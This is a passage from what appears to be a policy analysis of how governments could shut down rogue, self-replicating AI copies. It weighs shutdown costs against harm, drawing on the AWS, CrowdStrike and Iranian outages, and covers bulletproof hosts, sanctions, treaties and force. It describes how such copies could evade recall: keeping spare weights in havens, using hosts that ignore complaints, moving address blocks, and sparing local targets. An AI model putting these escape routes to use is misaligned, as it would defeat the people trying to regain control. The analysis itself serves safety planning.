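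Other papers make the general claim without separating the two cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes shutting down servers as ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that "there is no single off switch" for a growing population spread across many places. Recall may still be possible without a single switch, because many people can each turn off the machines they control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues instead that no authority could enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved. That is a failure of coordination, and governments could in principle create such an authority.

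Several obstacles in the technical view are also matters of choice. Sham companies succeed when sellers don't check their customers, and chips go untracked because nobody has required a register. Wijk called the effort needed to keep rogue AIs from acquiring any processors "crazy" in a world like that of 2024, which is a judgement about cost as much as feasibility. Willingness to act therefore matters a great deal before the copies disperse, but much less once they are running unseen on millions of personal computers.

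### Where the three views disagree

Each view may be right about different copies. In the earlier example of twenty known copies, the optimistic view fits the twelve in the American cloud, which one company can switch off. The refusal view fits the copy in the uncooperative state, and the technical view fits any copy that investigators never counted. Evidence for the refusal view would be authorities locating copies and leaving them running, while evidence for the technical view would be more copies appearing from unknown machines after authorities had shut down every copy they knew of.

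The views conflict most directly over delay. Ngo expects the rogue copies to reveal themselves as they multiply, while according to the refusal argument, waiting is dangerous because they multiply. Both can be right, since a larger population leaves more traces but also has more copies to find. Delay may therefore help investigators discover that rogue copies exist while making it harder to stop them all.

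The predictions below follow from the arguments for each view, although not every supporter has addressed every point.

| Point | Refusal view | Optimistic view | Technical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High enough that those in charge refuse or hesitate | Low for rented accounts, and acceptable elsewhere once harm is visible | Secondary, because even a very costly shutdown could miss copies |
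| Havens | A protecting state keeps copies running after others have acted | Major powers can put pressure on the states that shelter copies | Helpful to copies but not essential, since they can also hide in countries that want to stop them |
| Coordination | Fails because governments have different interests | A world able to pause AI development can also restrict rogue copies | Limits the number of copies but leaves survivors |
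| Delay | Turns a feasible recall into an impossible one | Less serious, because growing copies become easier to detect | Decisive before copies disperse, and of little importance afterwards |
| Preparation | Makes an order more likely and quicker | Slows early growth and makes shutdown cheaper | Works mainly by preventing escape and spread |

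## What shutting down data centres and networks would cost

Supporters of the optimistic and refusal views disagree about cost partly because they have different shutdowns in mind. Ngo was writing about rented servers, which a host can switch off one customer at a time, while Newman was writing about a product that thousands of businesses use. Nobody has yet closed a data centre or a network to stop a rogue AI, so the best evidence on cost comes from accidents at technology companies and from governments that cut off the internet during protests or war.

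### One account or one data centre

When a cloud company closes an account, only that customer's servers stop. If a rogue copy opened the account itself, closing it does almost no collateral damage. If the copy broke into a business's account, closing it takes the business offline too, and the harm depends on what the business does. A clothing shop would lose some sales, while a company that handles ambulance calls could not safely go offline without a backup.

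Switching off a whole data centre stops the services of every customer in it. Cloud companies limit this damage by dividing each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that customers can run their services in more than one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has six zones in its Northern Virginia region. During an outage there in October 2025, three zones had trouble starting new servers for over three hours while the other three had only minor problems, according to Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025). Customers who could use those other three zones fared better.

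Closing one data centre therefore costs customers fairly little if they already pay for spare capacity elsewhere. It costs much more for those who don't, such as the small tenants in the shared building that Colgan and colleagues describe. Spare capacity could also help a rogue copy survive the closure, if the copy keeps a second instance running in another zone.

### A cloud region

The October 2025 AWS outage, which lasted about fourteen and a half hours, is the closest measured case to closing a whole cloud region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two instances of an automated program that updated the same address record at nearly the same time and left it empty. As a result, other software could not find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend.

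The effects spread well beyond databases. People who phoned companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or error messages, and some customers could not sign in to manage their own servers. Parametrix lists the payment service Venmo and the share-trading platform Robinhood among the companies affected, along with McDonald's, which relied on AWS for ordering and checkout. Companies outside Northern Virginia were also affected, because many of AWS's worldwide services depend on that region for tasks such as checking passwords.

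Parametrix estimated the loss to American companies at $500–650 million, based on monitoring more than 7,000 online service providers, about 30% of which had some disruption. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it benefits if companies think outages are expensive. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated only what insurers might pay. It gave a range of $38–581 million and thought the low end more likely. Most cyber policies cover nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours, so many companies had to bear their own losses.

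Parametrix's estimate works out at roughly $34–45 million an hour, or about $1 billion a day. A week at that rate would cost American companies about $6–7.5 billion. According to AWS, servers that were already running when the outage began stayed up throughout, so a rogue copy on one of them could have kept running while American companies lost half a billion dollars. To stop it, AWS would have had to switch those servers off too. A deliberate shutdown would therefore probably cost more per hour than the outage did.

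Even so, economies absorb outages of this size fairly often. Nine days after the AWS outage, according to Actuarial Review, a mistaken configuration change caused widespread problems with a Microsoft network that delivers online content. CyberCube said the AWS outage was well within what insurers expect and price for. Officials could not reasonably refuse to close a region for a day on the grounds that the economy couldn't bear it.

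### Disabling computers in many places

The failure at CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, was much more expensive. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Wiping rogue copies from office and home computers could require similar work, so CrowdStrike is a better guide than AWS to what that would cost.

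Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix combined its records of which companies had failures with a model of what interruptions cost. The estimate omitted smaller companies, foreign companies and the knock-on losses of the large companies' customers, so the worldwide total was presumably higher. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10–20% of the loss. CyberCube's estimate of the insured loss, which CIO Dive reported as $400 million to $1.5 billion, is consistent with that.

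The loss depended heavily on which companies' computers failed. Computer Weekly reported that Parametrix expected six airlines to lose a total of $860 million, while 130 manufacturers with combined revenue of $3.4 trillion would lose only $36 million. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion. These two sectors bore 57% of the loss but earned only 20% of the revenue. An official who could exempt hospitals, banks and airlines from a shutdown would avoid much of its cost, provided that no copies were running on those organisations' machines.

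These totals leave out harm to patients. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues probed hospitals' internet connections from outside with a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring babies before birth. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% of those whose recovery the researchers could track took more than two days.

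The study shows that a sudden failure can interrupt care at a third of the hospitals studied, but it did not count injuries or deaths. It covered only hospitals that use records software from one company, Epic, and a system that stops responding to outside probes may still work inside the hospital.

Hospitals might suffer less if a government closed a cloud region than they did in the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix found that the healthcare companies CrowdStrike hit hardest were less exposed to past outages at the big cloud companies. Payment apps and online ordering were prominent among the services the AWS outage disrupted.

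### A national network

Iran's government cut the country off from the internet twice in 2026. The first blackout began on 8 January, during protests, and lasted about three weeks. The second began on 28 February, just after American and Israeli air strikes, and lasted 87 days, until 26 May. For nearly all of its first 52 days, traffic across Iran's borders stayed below 1% of its usual level, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*.

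Simon Migliano, a researcher at the privacy company PrivacyCo, estimated that Iran's January internet blackout cost $37.4 million a day and more than $780 million in all. Nobody measured the losses directly. According to Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis*, he used a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks that draws on World Bank and other official data to estimate lost productivity, online sales and remote work.

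Iranian estimates of the direct loss are similar, but they vary widely once they include indirect effects. During the second shutdown, Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at $70–80 million. He compared the daily damage to destroying four bridges worth about $20 million each, so his total may have been $80 million. He put indirect losses at about twice direct losses, whereas in January Iran's telecommunications minister had put the damage to the wider economy at about ten times the damage to the digital economy.

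At $70–80 million a day, the 87-day shutdown would have cost about $6–7 billion. Kolahi also said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses could lose their jobs. Air strikes were damaging the economy at the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate the cost of the shutdown from that of the war.

Iran let favoured companies, institutions and people stay connected, and later sold access to business owners and academics. Similar exemptions could keep hospitals and banks online during a recall. But they would save less than one might expect because, as Mehdi Omidvar of Iran's Guilds Chamber pointed out, reconnecting a business does little good if its customers are still offline. A rogue AI copy on an exempt organisation's computers would also stay connected.

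New ways of connecting to the internet can make a network shutdown harder and push governments towards more damaging measures. In September, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). A government trying to shut down rogue AI copies that have satellite connections might face the same choice.

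Iran also shows that a government will sometimes accept the cost of a shutdown. Its leaders acted to protect their own rule during protests and war, and ordinary Iranians bore much of the expense. In a recall, officials would have to impose similar costs for a benefit that would mostly go to people in other countries.

### Why a planned shutdown would differ from an accident

A planned shutdown could do less damage than an accidental outage because a government could first tell hospitals to print patient lists and airlines to land their planes. The government could also choose the time. Parametrix says the worst phase of the AWS outage did less damage because it happened overnight in the United States. But a public warning would reach the rogue copies, which could move before the shutdown began. A government that kept its plans secret to prevent this would lose most of the savings from advance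 notice.

Accidental outages usually end once engineers have repaired the fault. In a recall, investigators would also have to confirm that the machines were clean before reconnecting them, which could take far longer. Cyberattacks on hospitals are a better guide to that delay. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the CrowdStrike failure, puts the average disruption after a successful attack at more than 24 days and the average cost at $10 million. Most hospitals recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within six hours. The article doesn't say how much of the disruption after an attack is due to checking machines.

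Restarting can be slow even when nobody is resisting. AWS engineers restored the missing address record in about two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages new servers had too much overdue work to catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for fixing it. That system took about three more hours to recover, and Amazon's server-rental service as a whole returned to normal more than eleven hours after engineers restored the record. With a plan, engineers could restart services in stages and avoid such a backlog.

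A longer shutdown would also change who pays. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* notes that the waiting period in cyber policies may limit what companies can claim after a short outage. A shutdown lasting weeks would outlast the waiting period, and insurers would face much larger claims unless their policies excluded government-ordered outages.

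### Worldwide measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the most detailed study of worldwide shutdown. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with global reach. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread, or probably would spread, around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them. He told Vox that he chose the worldwide options because people suggest such "wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through.

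One way to shut down the internet is to interfere with routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The United States would need to control all or nearly all of these companies, most of which are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically. Forging or revoking the security certificates that some networks use to check announcements would require control of fewer organisations, but too few networks use those certificates for this to work everywhere.

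The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 13 servers stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies of addresses stored elsewhere had expired. People would find the internet almost unusable, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and carry on.

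Governments could also disconnect the internet physically. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks, and undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most of it. But satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain. A thorough disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement.

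These methods would temporarily stop copies from spreading or coordinating but would not delete any, so investigators would have to find and delete them without using the internet. Vermeer expects massive economic harm, and harm to people who rely on systems for emergency services, traffic control and industry, but gives no figure. Kolahi's estimate implies a loss of about 80 or 90 cents a day for each Iranian. At that rate, the worldwide loss would be $6–7 billion a day. The true figure would probably be much higher, because richer countries do more business online and some Iranian companies kept their access.

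Vermeer's most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 weapons to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

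Nobody knows how well a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would disable data centres. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might leave the computers working but wreck the power lines that people depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

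His third option is to release software that would fight the rogue AI. Self-copying programs, which he calls digital vermin, could occupy the computing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI could seek out the copies and delete them. Either would have to break into computers around the world, including many whose owners had done nothing wrong. An off switch built into the software would limit the damage afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

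Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other options, though it remains speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have one advantage, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But it might need so much independence to win that people would lose control of it as well. Vermeer suggests starting with software, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Software has to come first because it cannot spread through a network that is already off. He concludes that prevention and planning with other countries are better than relying on any of these measures.

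### When a shutdown would be worth the cost

Officials can compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm it would prevent. Ordering one is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, r is the share of the loss that the shutdown would avert, L is the loss if nobody acts, and C is the collateral cost. The left side is the loss that a shutdown can be expected to prevent. Attribution matters because it changes p, which helps to explain why the players in the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran wanted to know who was behind the attack.

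Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown costs $50 billion (C), a real threat would cause $10 trillion in losses (L), and the shutdown would prevent 90% of those losses (r = 0.9). If the threat is real, the shutdown saves $9 trillion. It is therefore worth ordering if the probability that the threat is real (p) is above 50 ÷ 9,000, which is about 0.56%, or one in 180.

Suppose that copies in havens would survive and do most of the damage anyway, so that r falls to 0.05. The shutdown would then save only $500 billion, and p would have to exceed 10%. The officials would need eighteen times as much confidence that the threat is real, even though the threat itself is the same.

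A country acting alone may also count only its own share of the loss. Suppose it bears the whole $50 billion cost but counts only 4% of the $10 trillion loss, or $400 billion, since 4% is roughly the American share of the world's population. With r at 0.9, a shutdown would save it $360 billion, so p would have to be above about 14% for the shutdown to be worth the cost to that country. If p were between 0.56% and 14%, a shutdown would benefit the world but not the country that had to order it. That country's threshold would fall if other countries paid part of the cost.

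| How much probability a shutdown needs | Shutdown averts 90% of the loss | Shutdown averts 5% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Officials count the whole world's loss | 0.56% | 10% |
| Officials count 4% of the loss but bear all of the cost | 14% | No probability is high enough |

In the last case, the shutdown would save the country at most $20 billion, so the country would be better off refusing even if the threat were certain. Havens and narrow national interests can each make a recall harder to justify, and together they can make refusal the rational choice for every country acting alone.

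The 0.56% threshold makes shutdown look easier to justify than it probably is. At the Iranian rate, a worldwide internet shutdown costing $50 billion would last about a week, and at a realistic rate it would probably be much shorter. Vermeer's analysis gives little reason to think that such a shutdown would avert 90% of the loss, because the copies would still exist when the network came back. A worldwide shutdown would more plausibly have a higher C and a lower r, which could raise the threshold many times.

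False alarms are another difficulty. If officials shut down the internet every time they saw a threat with a 0.56% probability of being real, they would do so needlessly about 179 times for each real threat. The needless shutdowns would cost almost $9 trillion. Under the rule, that counts as breaking even, but a government would probably lose public support after even a few of them. Where alarms are common, officials need either better evidence or a cheaper measure.

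Extreme measures raise the cost of a shutdown (C), so even a very large expected loss from the AI (L) does not automatically justify a step such as the nuclear pulse. Destroying the power grid would hamper the people trying to fight the AI, and a nuclear war could do as much harm as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### When a targeted shutdown is cheap

A supporter of the optimistic view could object that hardly any recall would need measures on this scale, because a host that knows which servers run the rogue copies can switch off only those. If closing a few accounts costs $100,000 and averts only 1% of the same $10 trillion loss, it is worth doing when the chance that the threat is real exceeds one in a million. Cost would be a poor reason to refuse to switch off the twelve copies in the American cloud in the earlier example.

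The objection holds when investigators can tell the rogue copies' machines from everyone else's and the hosts are willing to act. It is weaker when copies run inside ordinary customers' systems, because officials who cannot tell which machines are infected may have to shut down a whole building or region. Better detection can therefore save a lot of money. The objection also fails for copies on millions of home computers, where the cost of removal would be more like that of the CrowdStrike outage.

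Cheap measures can also weaken the case for expensive ones. Suppose that targeted shutdowns would avert 80% of the loss at negligible cost, and that adding a $50 billion internet shutdown would raise this to 90%. The internet shutdown would avert only an extra 10% of the loss, or $1 trillion, so it would be worth ordering only if p were above 5%. An official could reasonably order the targeted shutdowns at once and refuse the internet shutdown until there was better evidence.

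## Hosts and states that would refuse to help

Switching off a few servers is cheap only if whoever controls them agrees to do it. In the earlier example of twenty copies, two ran on the servers of a host that ignores complaints, and one ran in a state that would not cooperate. Those three could restore the original number within days, so a recall depends on how long such hosts and states can keep refusing. The closest evidence comes from criminals, who have rented servers from uncooperative hosts for years, and from governments' attempts to put those hosts out of business.

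### How bulletproof hosting survives

*Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the American cyber agency CISA wrote with other American agencies and partners in five countries, defines a bulletproof host as one that knowingly leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. Such a host relies on a chain of companies between the person complaining and the machine, and needs no secret technology.

Regional registries allot blocks of internet addresses to companies, which can lease them to others. A hospital under attack can look up the registered holder of the attacking address, but that holder may be a shell company with no staff. The shell company may pass the complaint to a reseller, who passes it to the host, who does nothing. CISA and its partners write that these hosts do not respond in good faith to subpoenas or court orders. Some demand burdensome paperwork before considering a police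 request.

Bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers stolen or leased from legitimate data centres and cloud companies, which may not know who the real customers are. A host often spreads its servers across many networks, so they make up a small part of each. An internet provider that blocks a whole network to stop one criminal therefore also cuts off lawful customers.

If providers do block a network, the host can apply to a registry for a new network number, which takes two to five business days, and move its addresses there. The machines can stay where they are, so a rogue copy on one of them would not have to transfer its weights or restart. It would lose its connection for a few days at most.

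CISA and its partners recommend that providers block individual IP addresses or small ranges where possible, and check new customers more carefully. A provider could ask for a one-cent bank payment, or have the customer email back a code, since fraudsters often use email accounts that can receive messages but not send them. Providers could also block a host's malicious addresses for 90 days at a time until it removes the customers responsible. These measures are all voluntary, and are partly meant to push criminals towards companies that respond to complaints. This would also help with a rogue copy, because a responsive company would close its account.

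### What happened after the 2025 sanctions

Sanctions freeze a company's assets in the countries that impose them and forbid people there to do business with it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host they accused of serving the ransomware gang LockBit. The same week, Dutch police took 127 of the host's servers offline in Amsterdam after an investigation lasting more than a year. Although Zservers was a Russian business, those servers were in a country whose police were willing to act.

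Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, was harder to stop. The US Treasury sanctioned it in July 2025, along with four of its leaders, two affiliated companies and a British front company. On 20 July Silent Push, a security firm, detected blocks of Aeza's addresses moving to a network run by Hypercore, another British company. The United States sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, four months after the move began. It also named Aeza's new director and a man accused of creating front companies and payment channels, according to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*. The UK government also sanctioned Aeza Group that day. In four months, even rogue copies that doubled only once every 30 days would multiply sixteenfold.

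Hypercore's network has not appeared on the global internet since 27 February 2026, according to routing records published by Hurricane Electric, an American carrier. Aeza itself may still be operating. An undated listing by IPinfo, which catalogues internet addresses, shows four carriers, including Hurricane Electric, connecting Aeza's main network to the rest of the internet. The listing may predate the sanctions, so it does not prove that an American company broke them.

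Carriers in other countries can also keep a sanctioned host online. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found in November that the German carrier aurologic was still a main route for Aeza's British company. Aurologic said that Aeza Group was not its contractual customer, that it saw little abuse and that it complied with German law. If it was right about the law, only a German or European decision could have forced it to cut the link.

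Advance notice makes evasion easier. The European Union sanctioned the owners of another host, Stark Industries, in May 2025. According to Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), the owners had learned of the plan from press reports about 12 days earlier and moved many of their IP addresses to a new Moldovan company. Nine days after the decision, the business changed its name and transferred assets to a Dutch company. Recorded Future (2025) could follow these moves because registry records for all the successor companies shared one email address, but tracking the host did not stop it.

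Media Land, also Russian, was the main target of sanctions that the United States, Britain and Australia imposed together in November 2025. The American sanctions also covered three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses, according to AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). One subsidiary is called Data Center Kirishi, after a town near St Petersburg. If Media Land owns its building, no foreign landlord could switch off the machines. There is little public evidence of how the sanctions have affected its business.

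In these cases sanctions disrupted payments and forced companies to reorganise, but only the Dutch police switched servers off. Such a host might still be less loyal to a rogue copy than to a ransomware gang. Bulletproof hosts are paid to ignore complaints, but they depend on local authorities tolerating them. An owner who learned that one customer might draw in the security services or a foreign military would have good reason to drop that customer.

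### Whether such a host could run a capable model

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which need about 1,050 gigabytes of memory when stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. That server can hold one copy of the weights, with about 78 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. Several agents could share those weights, but they would also have to share the remaining memory.

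Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory, usually at some cost in ability.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | 15 |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 4 |

The little evidence available about bulletproof hosts' hardware suggests they mostly rent out ordinary servers. Guidance from CISA and its partners says criminals use these hosts to control malware, send victims to fake websites and store illegal material, among other things. None of these uses needs an AI chip, and the guidance does not mention a host that supplies them. An eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot to risk on a machine that police might seize.

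Suitable servers exist in Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia more than 1,000 Dell servers, of a type built for eight AI chips, within five months for about $300 million. A well-connected host might obtain a few, but buyers who went to that much trouble probably wanted the machines for their own work.

A bulletproof host could rent an AI server from an ordinary cloud company and sublet it to a rogue copy. This would delay a shutdown, but the cloud company could switch off the copy as soon as investigators traced it.

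A haven might be more useful to a rogue system for jobs that need no AI chips. A disk there could hold a spare set of weights, and a new server elsewhere could download all 1,050 gigabytes in about two hours and twenty minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The system could then return even after investigators had stopped every running copy. A cheap server in the haven could also run one of the programs that carry no weights of their own.

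Bulletproof hosts could help a few copies survive, but not a large population. A thousand copies on separate servers would need 8,000 H200 chips and, at about 10 kilowatts per server, 10 megawatts of power. Only a substantial data centre could supply that, and its owner could hardly hide it from the state for long. A large population would therefore need a state that could not or would not stop it.

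### Why a state might not act

Some governments would not object to the recall but would be unable to help with it. They may lack trained investigators or not control the territory, as in the parts of Myanmar where armed groups protect compounds used for online fraud. Other countries could therefore offer these governments engineers and equipment. These places are unlikely to have large AI data centres, which need expensive chips and reliable electricity.

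Other governments could act but choose not to. Russian authorities have long left many ransomware groups alone while they attacked foreigners, but they acted against the hosting company Aeza over a crime in Moscow. In April 2025 a Moscow court ordered the detention of Aeza's chief and two employees, according to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions AEZA Group for supporting pro-Kremlin disinformation network Doppelgänger*. They were accused of providing servers for BlackSprut, an online drug market. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that the arrests followed an undercover purchase by a Moscow police officer. Foreign complaints had not led to such arrests. Aeza's network kept running even after the arrests, and a recall would require shutting down the servers.

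A government might also want to keep a rogue copy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI finding refuge this way in a rogue state's data centre. States already benefit from some bulletproof hosts. Aeza served the pro-Kremlin disinformation network Doppelgänger, and the European Commission linked Stark's owners to Russia's hybrid warfare. A leading model's weights would be worth far more to a government than a host's services.

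A state that wants a rogue copy's weights does not need to leave the copy running. Its engineers could copy the disk, shut down the rogue copy and run the model under their own control. The government would then have a stolen model, which is dangerous in a different way. The state would have a reason to keep the rogue copy running only if it valued what the copy was already doing, such as attacking a rival in a way the state could deny. Foreign governments would struggle to tell whether the state had taken control of the model or left the rogue copy running.

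### Legal assistance and the cybercrime treaties

Suppose French police trace a rogue copy to a server in another country. They have no power to search the building or seize the machine, so they ask for mutual legal assistance, a procedure in which one state gathers evidence for another. France's justice ministry sends a request to its counterpart, which checks that the request satisfies local law. A prosecutor or judge then approves a search, local police carry it out, and the two ministries pass the evidence back to France.

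States often help with a foreign investigation only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and they can refuse if they think helping would harm their sovereignty or security. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the oldest international cybercrime treaty, found in 2014 that replies normally took six to 24 months. Even if replies now come several times faster, copies that double every few days would run out of machines to occupy before the first reply arrived.

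The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001, now has about 80 parties, but Russia and China are not among them. Members must make hacking and similar acts crimes and maintain a 24-hour contact point. A member preparing a formal request for computer data can first ask another member to preserve the data for at least 60 days. This is much quicker than full legal assistance, but it keeps any model weights on the disk intact, whereas a recall is meant to remove them.

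The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime could reach the countries that stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Russia first proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. In October 2025, 72 states signed it in Hanoi, including Russia and China but not the United States. It provides for contact points like those of the Budapest Convention and lets states share electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison. It will not take effect until 40 states ratify it, and even then a state will be able to refuse a request on grounds of sovereignty or security.

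Neither treaty was written for software attacks that have no human suspect. When diplomats drafted the Budapest Convention, malicious programs did what their authors had designed them to do, so finding the author was a sensible way to stop them. Both treaties define their main offences as things a person does intentionally. A rogue copy might break into a company even though its developer never intended it to, its host didn't know about it, and nobody was instructing it.

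This gap matters less at the start, because police can open an investigation into an unknown hacker and the treaties' procedures would apply. But if they conclude that no person committed the break-in, there may be no crime left to investigate, even though the copy is as dangerous as before. A country could get round this by prosecuting a host that kept the copy running after a warning, but a prosecution takes time and depends on the same reluctant state. Neither treaty sets a deadline for switching off a dangerous machine in another country, because the drafters were mainly concerned with gathering evidence for trials.

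### What other countries could do without consent

Even when a local government is unhelpful, another country can sometimes put pressure on the machine's owner. American authorities, for example, can do this if an American company owns the data centre. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If foreign firms built them instead, Washington's leverage may shrink because it would have fewer owners to put pressure on.

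Export controls work earlier, by limiting where a capable copy can run. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally own the server in the memory calculation above. The American government also moved that month to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres in other countries. These controls may reduce the number of havens, but they don't affect chips already installed.

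Carriers could cut off a host or country that refuses to help from the outside world. This works best against a small host with few carriers, and much less well against a large country with many. Cutting off a whole country would cause the same harm as a national blackout, and would only isolate the copy without shutting it down.

A cyber operation could reach the machine directly. In 2019, the Washington Post reported that American military hackers had blocked internet access during the 2018 midterm elections at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had spread propaganda to American voters. That attack had to succeed for only a few days. A recall would require attackers to erase the running copy and every backup without being able to inspect the building. The host state might also be unable to tell the operation from spying or preparation for a larger attack.

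Bombing the data centre is the most drastic option. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider physical attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), as part of what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if a state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would fear both its success and a loss of control. Sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to strikes on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would have much to gain from seeking dominance.

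The same threat might persuade a government not to shelter a rogue copy, but the proposal suits large training projects better. Such a project occupies a known site for months, and rivals gain something even by delaying it. A single copy needs one server, which its protector can move, and a strike that misses a backup may achieve very little. The threatened government would also struggle to prove it had complied. It could let inspectors watch it switch off a server, but it could not show them that nobody had kept the file.

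A more serious objection to attacking a state that refuses to help is that the conflict could escalate. That state would have only the attacker's word that a rogue AI was the target, and it might suspect a pretext for crippling its AI industry. It could retaliate against the attacker's own data centres or power stations, which would probably do more damage than one rogue copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build AI data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the danger to civilians and the risk of misunderstanding, but they require rivals to trust each other's signals during a crisis.

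These dangers are greatest where the host state has nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Russia or China could start a war between nuclear powers, while a weak state would have few ways to respond. Force is therefore hardest to use against the states best able to run many copies. If force is ruled out there, copies in such a state will run until its own government decides to stop them. Every measure taken elsewhere then averts a smaller share of the loss, which reduces the benefit to be weighed against a shutdown's cost.

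### Why a host state might want the copy gone

A rogue copy might threaten the country it runs in as much as any other. It could steal from local companies, hack local hospitals or turn against officials who thought they controlled it. That country's government would also be best placed to stop it, since its police could enter the building where the copy runs. On this view, a government would not refuse to help for long, because none gains from having an uncontrolled system on its territory.

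Russia's treatment of Aeza gives this argument some support, because the authorities acted when a crime affected Moscow. But a rogue copy would give its host state less reason to act if it avoided local targets, as some ransomware does by checking a computer's language settings and sparing Russian speakers.

A government might also knowingly accept some danger. Suppose it expects sheltering a copy to be worth $1 billion, and sees a 5% chance that the copy will do $10 billion of damage at home. The expected damage is $500 million, so it keeps the copy. If other countries credibly threatened it with sanctions costing another $600 million, shutting the copy down would become the better choice. Sanctions that fail to close a host might therefore still persuade a government to shut the copy down, if it believes the sanctions will end once it complies.

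China's leaders have said publicly that they want AI to stay under human control. President Xi repeated this in Washington in September 2026, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). This general aim suggests that Chinese officials would take a warning about a rogue copy seriously, but it does not commit China to deleting an American company's model from a Chinese server.

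### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A rogue copy could fit either description. The White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would require its use.

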